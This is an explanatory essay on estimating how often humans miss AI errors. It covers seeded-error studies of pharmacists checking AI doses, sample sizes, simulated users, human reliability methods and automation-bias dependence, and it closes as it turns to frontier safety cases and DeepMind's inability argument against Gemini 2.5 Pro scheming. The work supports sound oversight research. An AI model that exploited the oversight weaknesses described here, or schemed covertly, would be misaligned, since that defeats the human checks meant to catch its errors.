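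Seeding errors also changes the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among L-like shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, students had to find either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other one. Pharmacists who meet many seeded overdoses may therefore get better at spotting overdoses without getting better at spotting dangerously low doses.

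The same thing happened on a commercial platform where people label medical images for prizes. Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% among the unlabelled images and set it at either 20% or 50% among the images on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when the share in the feedback images was 50%, although the unlabelled images were no easier.

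Most of this evidence comes from people searching or sorting images, and the lowest rate in both sets of experiments was 10%. It gives good reason to expect more misses at 0.5% than at 20%, but the hospital cannot use it to estimate how many more. In a letter-search study with a simulated AI by Matzen and colleagues, people who overestimated the AI's accuracy were much worse at finding the targets it had failed to mark. Pharmacists' beliefs about the error rate may therefore matter as well as the rate itself, and a study with 20% errors gives them the wrong idea of how often the AI makes mistakes.

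A better way is to seed errors into ordinary work. Many countries require airports to do this with baggage screening, where software adds a false image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells the screener afterwards. The hospital's software could add one wrong dose to each pharmacist's queue every day, and block it if the pharmacist approved it. Thirty pharmacists would face 300 seeded errors in ten working days. The rate of dangerous errors would double from 0.5% to 1%, still far below 20%. The seeded errors may themselves keep pharmacists alert, so the measured miss rate would strictly apply only while the hospital kept seeding them.

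If that is impractical, the hospital could run the test at several error rates, such as 20%, 5% and 1%. If the miss rate rose as errors became rarer, the hospital could not use the 20% result without adjustment.

Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX showed that researchers who seed an error in a study also have to reproduce the circumstances in which it usually occurs. In a study of pharmacists, for example, this could mean leaving a kidney result off the screen.

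### Instructions, time pressure and exposure

The warning "Look carefully, because the AI sometimes makes mistakes" belongs in a study of pharmacists only if every pharmacist will also hear it at work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that such a warning reduces how much people take on an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, 93% of the people who had been told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told.

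Coaching can also be unintentional. The pharmacists in Lester's study rated their trust in the AI's advice after every bottle they checked with its help, which may have reminded them to question it. Asking such questions at the end is safer. The hospital should tell participants that they are in a study and that some doses may be tests, then ask them to work as they normally would.

A user study should observe what people do in the situation, not just ask them what they would do. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator.

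Participants should work under the same time pressure as they would on the job. A pharmacist who takes four minutes over each dose in a quiet room may catch nearly every error, but 200 doses at that pace would take more than 13 hours. Researchers should record how long each check takes and compare the total with the length of a real shift. They should also include the phone calls and the queue at the counter, and spread the seeded errors across the day so that some appear when participants are tired.

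Some differences between a study and real work make people look worse. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a series of face-matching experiments, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It notes that mistakes had no consequences for the participants, who may have agreed with the AI because they had little reason to be careful. A pharmacist checking doses for imaginary patients might miss more errors than usual for the same reason. Frequent errors and the lack of consequences bias the result in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

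Length of exposure is the hardest condition to reproduce. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions were right for the first ten images, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Ten correct suggestions are far fewer than the 200 doses that pass between dangerous errors in the hospital. Stein argues that people grow used to a reliable system over months or years, which a session of an hour or two can't show. The hospital could recruit pharmacists who have already used the AI for several months. If the product is new, no such pharmacists exist, so the first study supports a claim only about the early period of use, and the hospital has to repeat the study later.

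### Professionals who received wrong advice

Several recent trials have given professionals wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

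The group given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger, about 28 points if the errors did not affect the other three.

The trial is good evidence that training and the freedom to ignore the AI do not reliably protect physicians from its errors. Its main outcome was a score for the quality of reasoning, so it does not provide a miss rate. The errors were also extremely common, and a physician who noticed one had good reason to look for more.

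Two other studies come closer to measuring a miss rate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported less trust in them.

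Lester's pharmacists did better, missing 23.3% of the errors with the yes-or-no screen and 16.7% with the confidence chart when the AI approved a wrongly filled bottle. The hospital can't use any of these figures as its own because the tasks differ too much from dose checking. But all of the miss rates are far above 2%, so a reviewer should want strong evidence before believing that the hospital's pharmacists are an exception.

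### How many errors the study needs

The comparison between Lester's two screens is less certain than the percentages make it look. Fifteen pharmacists used each screen with the AI, and each saw only two bottles that the AI had wrongly approved, which makes 30 decisions per screen. The pharmacists missed seven errors with the yes-or-no screen and five with the chart. Even if all the decisions were independent, the true miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42% for the yes-or-no screen and from 6% to 35% for the chart.

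A study with no misses at all can leave almost as much doubt. Suppose 15 people each face one seeded error and all of them catch it. If the true miss rate is p, each person has a chance of 1 − p of catching the error, and the chance that all n people do so is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

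p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the 15 people missed an error, the hospital could say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below 18%, because a higher rate would produce a perfect result less than one time in twenty. An 18% miss rate would let through nine of the 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 doses.

By the same reasoning, a small usability test can easily miss a problem. If a confusing label misleads 2% of users, there is a 74% chance (0.98^15) that it misleads nobody in a test with 15 participants.

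To support the hospital's limit of 2%, the study needs enough errors that a perfect result would be unlikely if the true miss rate were 2% or more. That means finding the smallest n for which 0.98^n is no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

The study therefore needs 149 independent seeded errors with no misses. Dividing 3 by the limit gives an approximate answer of 150.

That is the smallest possible study, and it is a harsh one. Suppose the pharmacists really miss only 1% of errors, which is twice as good as the hospital requires. The chance that they catch all 149 is 0.99^149, or 22%, so the study would fail nearly four times out of five. A larger study can allow some misses and still support the claim:

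| Seeded errors | Most misses allowed | Chance of success if the true miss rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% |
| 313 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

The hospital has to choose the size of the study before it starts. If it planned for 149 errors, saw one miss and then continued to 236, it would be giving itself a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence would no longer hold. Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan in advance. When technical problems forced them to change the rule for ending data collection, they reported the change.

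All of these figures assume that the seeded errors are independent, but errors that the same person checks are not. A careless pharmacist may miss several, and a careful one may catch them all. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, written ρ. At 0, a pharmacist's result on one error tells you nothing about their result on the next. At 1, each pharmacist either catches every error or misses every error, so ten errors per person reveal no more than one. When each person faces m errors, this formula gives the effective number:

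effective errors = total errors / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 30 pharmacists from several hospitals face ten errors each, for a total of 300. With a correlation of 0.1, the total shrinks by a factor of 1.9, to about 158 effective errors. That is just above 149, so a perfect result would support the claim. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and only about 107 effective errors remain. Even if nobody missed anything, the hospital could then claim only that the miss rate was below about 2.8%. (Putting the effective number into the earlier formula is an approximation, but it is close enough for planning.)

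Recruiting more participants helps much more than showing each participant more errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the hospital could reach 149 effective errors by recruiting 42 pharmacists instead of 30. With only 30, it would have to show each pharmacist nearly 600 errors.

If nobody in the study misses anything, the hospital can't use it to estimate how misses cluster, so it has to get the correlation elsewhere. It could use a value from an earlier study with more failures, or assume a pessimistic one. The correlation matters less if the hospital tests everyone on its own rota and makes a claim only about those people, because the hospital doesn't have to generalise to other pharmacists. But that claim wouldn't cover anyone who joins later.

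Misses can also cluster around particular errors. If all 30 pharmacists see the same ten wrong doses, the study has 300 decisions but only ten examples of what the AI gets wrong. One especially deceptive dose could produce 30 misses, or the study could leave it out by chance. Giving each pharmacist a different selection from a large collection of the AI's real errors largely avoids this problem.

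### Language models as stand-ins for users

A language model playing the user may be a poor substitute for real participants, even though recruiting dozens of pharmacists is slow and expensive. Bean's simulated patients did much better than the real participants and were far too uniform. They tried each scenario ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. Their results on a scenario only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict at all whether real people would name a relevant condition.

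Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users rely on an AI's answers as people do. They started from an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The answers covered five subjects and began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty. When an answer about college mathematics began confidently, people relied on it 90.1% of the time. One language model relied on these answers 5.2% of the time and another 94.8%. The second model was close to people on these answers, but it also relied on 83.3% of the hesitant mathematics answers, where people relied on 14.6%.

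The best model in a second version of the test was still wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average, whereas assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may well do better. A developer who wants to use one as evidence would have to show that it does better on the task in question, which requires human results for comparison.

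Tests with simulated users also mismeasured the shopping agent's performance. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points. With real Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance may explain some of the gap on the hardest tasks, because the researchers had picked tasks that failed in all five simulated runs. The simulated customers were also politer and asked more questions than the real ones, and they matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English less closely than speakers of Standard American English.

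Simulated participants can also show effects that experiments on people did not find, which is particularly relevant to safeguards. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but where the original experiments had found no significant effect, the models produced one up to 83% of the time. A simulation could therefore easily suggest that a warning label works when real users would ignore it.

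A study can't use simulated participants to support a claim about the last hour of a pharmacist's shift. Tiredness is one of the things the study has to measure, and simulated participants never get tired, though some researchers count that as an advantage.

Simulated users are still worth using before the real study begins. Hullman and colleagues consider them useful for exploring ideas and finding flaws in a design, and *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) offers them as support for early design work, not as a replacement for human studies. The hospital could run a few hundred simulated pharmacists through its test to find confusing instructions or seeded errors that are too obvious. It might also find technical faults like the one that made Bean and colleagues replace 98 participants, when the models failed to respond in time.

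Hullman and colleagues describe a more rigorous way to combine simulated and human results, which they call statistical calibration. Suppose real pharmacists miss 2% of 300 seeded errors, and a language model predicts 5% for the same errors, which is 3 percentage points too high. If the model then predicts 6% for 10,000 further errors, subtracting those 3 points gives a corrected estimate of 3%. Under stated assumptions, the correction removes the model's bias, and the extra predictions can make the estimate more precise.

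Adding simulated trials would probably help the hospital only a little. At a miss rate of 2%, the 300 human trials contain only six misses from which to estimate the correction. Unless the model predicts well which errors people will miss, thousands of simulated trials will not make the result much more certain than the 300 human trials alone.

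## Estimating human error with human reliability analysis

The hospital can test its 2% limit on missed errors directly, because the test needs only 149 seeded errors. Other claims about people are much stricter. To support a claim that people fail at a task no more than once in 10,000 attempts, a study would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A crew that rehearsed its response to a reactor accident in a simulator once every working day would need about 120 years to make that many attempts.

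Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how often people fail when the failures are too rare to count. An analyst divides a task into steps, works out how each could go wrong, and uses data and judgement about similar steps to estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails at a defined task in defined conditions. Most of the methods come from the nuclear industry, and many descend from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) presented in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

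### The steps of an analysis

Bell and Swain (1983) wrote an early step-by-step procedure for using THERP. The sequence that ONR now expects has four steps before anyone calculates a probability. Applied to the hospital's pharmacist, it would look like this:

1. Task breakdown. The analyst lists what the pharmacist does, in order, and how long each part takes: read the AI's dose, open the kidney results, check their date, compare, then approve or change the dose. The list has to describe the work as people do it. If pharmacists open the kidney results only for elderly patients, the analyst writes that down, whatever the procedure requires.
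2. Error analysis. For each part, the analyst asks what could go wrong, what would follow and what might reveal the mistake in time. This includes violations, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. A pharmacist who misreads the date of a kidney result has made an error, and one who skips the results because of the queue has committed a violation. A clearer date would help with the error but not with the violation.
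3. Performance shaping factors. These are conditions that help or hinder the task, such as time, training, screen layout and staffing. They can change while the task is under way. In a reactor fire, smoke may build up, and in a pharmacy the queue may double at five o'clock.
4. Dependence. The analyst looks for failures that make other failures more likely, whether they involve one person, several people, or people and an automated system.
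5. Numbers. Each action gets a probability. Where the argument relies on several actions, the analyst adjusts the later probabilities for dependence on the earlier ones. Finally, the analyst may cap the reliability claimed for the whole sequence, to allow for errors that nobody predicted and for conditions that affect everyone, such as a heavy workload.

ONR also expects the calculation to be repeatable, so that a second analyst would get a similar result. This is hard to achieve because several of the inputs are judgements.

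### Ranking the evidence

Analysts need information about how people do the task, and ONR wants it from the most realistic source practicable. From least to most realistic, the main sources for the pharmacy would be:

- A tabletop exercise, in which analysts, designers and pharmacists talk through the task using screenshots and the written procedure. They can do this before the product exists, but people may leave out shortcuts they no longer notice.
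- A mock-up, physical or virtual, on which pharmacists show what they would do.
- A walkthrough at the real workstation. This might reveal that the kidney results are four clicks away, or that the telephone is across the room.
- A trial in the working pharmacy or a realistic simulation, with the usual queue, interruptions and faults.

ONR expects more realism the more novel, complex or important the task is. Its guide suggests that a highly realistic simulation may be justified for work as hazardous as dismantling parts of a nuclear site.

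Incident reports are harder to place in this ranking. They come from real work and can reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate, but ONR warns against choosing a probability from them alone, because people under-report failures. Under-reporting could be severe in a pharmacy, since a missed overdose may go unnoticed unless somebody connects it with the patient's symptoms. If staff discovered and reported only one miss in ten, a true miss rate of 10% would look like 1%.

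### Turning conditions into a probability

In SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), a widely used method, much of the result comes from the analyst's ratings. The method starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting information to simply deciding to act. The analyst then rates eight shaping factors, and each rating has a multiplier for the starting probability.

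Suppose a newly hired pharmacist has barely enough time to check a dose and is under high stress. For diagnosis, the multipliers are 10 for the time, 2 for the stress and 10 for the lack of experience:

0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2

A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the method has a correction, which Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain for analysts at the US nuclear regulator. The three multipliers combine to 200, and the corrected probability is:

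(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × (200 − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

By this estimate, the new pharmacist would get about two such decisions in three wrong.

Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one cause twice. If the pharmacist is stressed only because time is short, the analyst should probably drop the multiplier for stress, which makes the uncorrected result exactly 1. Taken literally, the guidance is to correct only results greater than 1, so dropping the multiplier would raise the estimate from 67% to 100%. A sensible analyst would apply the correction anyway and get about 50%. The 67% is therefore only a rough estimate.

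Small differences in rating matter more when conditions are good. With every factor rated as normal, diagnosis and action together have an error probability of about 1.1%, within the hospital's limit of 2%. If the analyst rates stress as high, both probabilities double and the total is 2.2%, over the limit. Whaley and colleagues reserve "high" for situations outside what people have experienced or trained for, so a busy afternoon would probably count as normal, but another analyst watching the same pharmacist could rate the stress as high.

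HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, 1986) adjusts for conditions more gradually. The analyst chooses a general type of task, which has its own starting probability of error, and then judges how fully each unfavourable condition applies. A shortage of time can multiply the probability by up to 11. For a shortage judged to be 40% of the worst case, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1), or 5. At 20% it would be 3. Frazer Nash's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a consultancy report for ONR, says that HEART focuses more strongly on psychology than any other published method in regular use for calculating error probabilities.

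The US regulator's staff have developed a newer method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It separates the chance of running out of time from the chance of failing at the task itself. For the task, it considers how people detect a problem, understand it, decide, act and coordinate with other teams. In pilot tests, an earlier IDHEAS method, which Frazer Nash reviews, dealt better with how people think, but it took considerable resources and still relied on analysts to judge the conditions.

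### Two checkers and one judgement

Suppose the hospital finds that its pharmacists miss 10% of the AI's dangerous errors, five times the limit. It adds a second pharmacist, who would also miss 10% when working alone. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is within the limit, but this is valid only if the two checks are independent.

They may well not be. An error that deceived one pharmacist may deceive another, and someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a dose may look less carefully. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. If p is the second pharmacist's miss rate when working independently, a formula for each level gives the chance of missing an error that the first pharmacist has already missed:

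| Dependence | Formula | Second pharmacist also misses | Both miss | Dangerous doses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 5 |

The hospital can claim to meet its limit of one dangerous dose only if the analyst rates dependence as low rather than moderate.

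The formulas also suggest that money spent on separating the two checks would help far more than money spent on finding a better checker. At high dependence, even a second pharmacist who never missed an error when working alone would miss half of the errors that got past the first, and the joint rate would still be 5%.

A SPAR-H analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering whether the same person or crew does both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether any new information arrives in between. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence to mindset, meaning that a mistaken picture of the situation carries over from one task to the next until something corrects it. They consider a second checker likely to be dependent on the first person if the two know and trust each other and the check does not use a form.

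A second pharmacist who sits beside the first, sees the first approval and reads the same screen would hardly be independent. The hospital could hide the first decision from the second pharmacist, have them work in another room and require them to write down the kidney result before approving the dose. But if both pharmacists get that result from the same out-of-date database, they can still make the same mistake. Getting the result directly from the laboratory would prevent this.

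HRA methods differ on what to assume when the evidence is unclear. In THERP, analysts assume that the small steps of a task are dependent unless they can justify treating them as independent. Whaley and colleagues reverse this default for the larger events usually analyzed with SPAR-H, such as two separate responses to an accident, because they see no reason to expect a shared mindset. Two checks of one dose are much closer to small steps in a single task, so the hospital should have to justify treating them as independent.

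For a series of checkers, SPAR-H has the analyst assume at least moderate dependence when a checker's miss would be the third error in a sequence, and at least high dependence when it would be the fourth, unless there is a compelling reason to assume less. Whaley and colleagues limit this rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters. If the AI's wrong dose counted as the first error, the second pharmacist would have at least moderate dependence and the hospital's claim would fail. Adding a third pharmacist, at high dependence, would lower the joint miss rate to about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% for three independent pharmacists.

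Herberger and Boring criticize THERP's formulas because the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. In the pharmacy example, the second pharmacist's chance of missing the error jumps from 23% at one level to 55% at the next.

The hospital could avoid choosing a level of dependence by judgement if it gave both pharmacists the same seeded errors, under the procedure they will use at work, and counted how many got past both. If none of 149 independent errors got past both, the study would support the 2% claim.

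### Probabilities too small to believe

Multiplying several error probabilities together quickly gives a very small one. Four independent checkers who each miss 5% of errors would together miss 1 in 160,000. ONR advises its inspectors to be cautious when an operator claims a human error probability below 1 in 100,000, whether for one action or for several combined. Inspectors may ask whether an engineered safeguard could replace the human action, and whether the analysis accounts for dependence across the whole sequence of events.

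Whaley and colleagues suggest the same figure as a lower bound for a single human error probability. Their example is heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours. Anyone who claims that an operator will fail at an hour-long task only once in a million attempts has not allowed for the chance that the operator dies during it. Analysts can ignore such remote possibilities at ordinary error rates but not at one in a million, and there are too many to list.

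Whaley and colleagues expect error probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 for operators responding to an accident. They associate much lower probabilities only with highly practised, repetitive work, such as dismantling weapons. Plenty of time does not guarantee success. The operators at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, made mistakes despite having many hours to respond.

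The hospital's overall target of 1 in 10,000 looks close to this range, but the pharmacist can miss up to 1 in 50 of the AI's dangerous errors, because the AI makes them in only 1 dose in 200. That miss rate is well within what people can achieve at some tasks. If the AI made dangerous errors in 1 dose in 10, the pharmacist could miss only 1 in 1,000 of them.

### Predictions compared with performance

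Two large projects have tested HRA methods against the behaviour of real operating crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how crews would handle simulated reactor accidents, and the organisers compared the predictions with how the crews performed in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The US HRA Empirical Study made a similar comparison with crews from an American plant, and had more than one team apply the same method to reveal differences between analysts. According to Frazer Nash, SPAR-H's predictions were relatively optimistic in both studies.

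Even projects of this size are too small to verify a low probability of error. The international study had 14 crews, and if all 14 succeeded at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, by the formula used earlier for seeded errors. Such studies can show whether analysts predicted which tasks would be difficult and why, but they cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

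In an experiment that Frazer Nash also reviews, Liu and Li (2014) had students follow simplified emergency procedures on a small simulated plant, and collected enough errors to examine SPAR-H's multipliers. SPAR-H again predicted too few errors, though students would be expected to make more than trained operators. The effects of stress and experience were in line with the multipliers. The effect of complexity depended on how much time and experience people had, but SPAR-H gives complexity the same multiplier whatever the other conditions are.

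Analysts may also put the wrong conditions into a sound formula. Frazer Nash cites research by Dang and Stempfel (2012) that found discrepancies between people's working conditions and analysts' ratings of them. Practitioners know that they sometimes rate a factor differently from their colleagues because of optimism, unfamiliarity with the work or a wish to reach a particular answer. A hospital that has already bought the AI may also want a particular answer.

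### When the controls moved onto screens

The nuclear industry has already had to ask whether its methods for estimating human error still work after a change of technology. Many of these methods are older than computer interfaces. Work for the UK regulator, about a decade before the Frazer Nash report, showed that such methods can perform poorly at estimating the errors people make when using computer interfaces.

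An operator at a panel of dials can see most of the plant's readings at once. On a computer, the operator has to find the right page, remember what was on the last one and notice when a value has stopped updating. Frazer Nash, citing Julius and colleagues (2014), adds that operators may rely too much on digital controls and find their own mistakes harder to recognise. A single fault can also corrupt both a reading and the prompt that tells operators which procedure to follow. Similarly, a fault in the database that supplies kidney results to the AI and the pharmacist could mislead both.

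Some researchers would look for such problems by mapping every state an interface can be in and every action that moves it from one state to another. Thimbleby, whose work Frazer Nash discusses, argues that even simple interactive devices are too complex for user trials to check reliably. The published examples are mostly small devices, such as calculators and ticket machines, and Frazer Nash expects the method to be very laborious for a nuclear plant. A chatbot would be even harder to map. Its developers could map the buttons and menus but hardly the conversations, because users can type anything and the reply may differ each time.

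Frazer Nash doubts that an analyst can understand the full complexity of a computer interface and convert it into a reliable starting probability and set of multipliers. Newer methods focus more on human thinking, but Frazer Nash considered them not yet fully developed. Five years later, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) listed scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

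### Applying the methods to people who work with AI

The methods generally assume that trained staff follow written procedures on equipment that stays the same. Reactor operators work in roughly these conditions. The hospital's pharmacists have training and procedures, but the AI may change with every update. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache usually has no training or procedure for using it, and may not know when the model changes.

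SPAR-H can still produce a number for the chatbot user. The multipliers are 10 for low experience and 50 for missing procedures, which gives a corrected error probability of 83%. But the method would give the same probability for a person asking about a headache and one asking for a pasta recipe if an analyst rated both the same way. ONR expects anyone who takes a probability from a database to show that the original conditions were sufficiently similar to the new ones. This would be hard to show for a reactor crew and someone using a chatbot at home.

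The case for using HRA is stronger where people have a defined job. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper from the Halden project, Bye (2026) concludes that traditional methods can analyse teams of humans and AI in nuclear plants if they start from the human, as most modern methods do. The key factor is the person's role in relation to the technology, and an advisory system built with AI may not create new kinds of human failure compared with older automation.

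This is a reasonable argument for the first steps of an analysis, because a pharmacist still has to notice, understand, decide and act, whatever software proposed the dose. The argument is weaker for the numerical estimates, because the difficulty of catching an error depends on what the error looks like. A wrong dose that a language model supports with a fluent and plausible reason may be harder to catch than an impossible value on a faulty gauge.

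Bye also warns that people who have only monitored a system for a long time may be unable to step in when it fails, and that a generation that has never done the work by hand may struggle to review it. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", having a language model give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them active. The hospital's plan to seed errors into ordinary work is a more controlled version of this, because its software blocks any seeded dose that a pharmacist approves.

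A second paper from July 2026, *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, applies HRA to the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX accident. Jafarli and Al-Douri divided the crew's response into five tasks, from holding the control column to trimming the aircraft by hand. They identified seven ways the crew failed or could have failed, and used a network of causes, such as stress and poor training, to calculate the probabilities of failure. Trimming by hand had the highest probability, while holding the column and moving the cutout switches had the lowest.

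The ranking matches what happened, but the analysts took the conditions from the accident reports and knew where the crew had succeeded, so the match cannot show that the method would have predicted the accident. The qualitative part is more persuasive. It connects the crew's difficulty in trimming by hand with their earlier failure to switch off the automatic throttle, which left the aircraft flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel. An analyst who looked at each task separately could miss that connection.

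Jafarli and Al-Douri conclude that analysts still need to define how AI systems fail, estimate how often, and combine this with the analysis of the human. Their case study does not show how to do that for an AI, because MCAS was conventional software that responded to a false sensor reading. A sensible first step for the hospital would be to sort the AI's dangerous errors into types, such as wrong units, out-of-date kidney results and confused drug names, and measure the miss rate for each.

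### The AI as a source of dependence

Dependence can also arise between the AI and the person checking it. A pharmacist who calculates a dose from scratch may occasionally get it wrong, but those mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the pharmacist sees the AI's dose first, they can end up repeating its error.

Stein, in a paper for the same 2026 conference as Bye's, treats automation bias as a risk that develops gradually when experts use AI to review safety documents. Stein describes the same mechanism that HRA calls "dependence", though without using the term. Once an AI has suggested what the problem is, reviewers may search less widely for other problems, and if the AI flags nothing, they may take that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

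THERP's formulas give a rough idea of how many more errors this could let through. Suppose pharmacists working alone would fail to recognise 2% of the dangerous doses that the AI proposes. If seeing the AI's proposal creates even low dependence, the formula raises the miss rate to 6.9%, and three or four of the 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 doses get through, which exceeds the limit of one. At high dependence, the miss rate is 51% and about 26 get through. Swain and Guttmann devised the formulas for tasks that people perform, so these figures only illustrate how a little dependence could make the hospital's claim false.

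Adding people does not necessarily solve the problem. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag. Each member of a team may assume that someone else has checked. If the hospital's two pharmacists both start from the AI's dose, hiding the first pharmacist's decision from the second removes their dependence on each other but not their dependence on the AI.

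Even trained operators with a formal duty to decide can trust a system too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. Stein describes an analysis that attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the system's classifications, and traced that trust more to development, training and organisational culture than to individual crews.

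Stein's main remedy is for a qualified reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the AI's output. This addresses the dependence directly, but it takes a lot of extra work, and Stein recommends it only where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify that work. A pharmacist who worked out all 200 doses independently would gain little from the AI. The hospital could require this independent calculation for the drugs on its kidney list, and have the software show the AI's dose only after the pharmacist has entered one.

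Making one person clearly responsible may also help. Stein cites research in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer automation bias errors, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. If two pharmacists sign for the same dose, the hospital should specify what each is confirming.

### Doing the analysis without the numbers

Defenders of HRA argue that much of its value comes from the analysis done before calculating any probabilities, which could make it worthwhile for an AI developer despite these weaknesses. ONR does not require numbers in every safety case, and it expects operators who do supply them to do the qualitative analysis first. Frazer Nash goes further for computer interfaces. It wants more convincing evidence that designers looked thoroughly for possible errors and changed the design to reduce them, because methods for calculating the probabilities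 are not yet good enough.

An analysis without numbers still depends on the analyst's judgment, and an analyst who would misjudge a multiplier may also overlook an error. If the analyst wrongly lists "takes a missing flag to mean that the dose is safe" as a likely mistake, the hospital tests for it, finds nothing and loses a little time, whereas wrongly rating dependence as low may lead the hospital to accept a system that exceeds its limit. Leaving a likely mistake off the list is more serious than wrongly including one, so the list should draw on pharmacists, walkthroughs and incident reports as well as the analyst's imagination.

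ONR also warns against using numbers to avoid qualitative analysis. An operator may assume that people always fail, show that the plant is still safe enough, and conclude that nobody needs to analyse the human tasks. ONR is wary of this for important tasks, because the operator may have missed some errors or the dependence between them, and would never make reasonable improvements. ONR also does not accept that a task needs less analysis because people will rarely have to do it, since rare tasks are unfamiliar and therefore need more.

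The maker of a translation app could do the qualitative steps for a diner with a nut allergy without estimating any probabilities. The task breakdown would show that the diner has to see the "low confidence" label, connect it with the allergy notice and ask the staff. The error analysis would include a diner who photographs only half the notice, and the shaping factors would include dim light, hunger and a waiter who speaks another language. The dependence step would show that asking the staff is not an independent check if the diner uses the same app to translate the waiter's answer, because the app can repeat its mistake.

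## How frontier AI safety cases treat claims about people

Few safety cases for frontier AI give anyone a task as clear as the pharmacist's, but many depend on how people respond to the AI. That response can be measured, inferred from other evidence (such as tests of the model), or assumed.

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They made an inability argument, which holds that an AI is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Their argument depended on how well people oversee the model as well as on what the model can do.

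### DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

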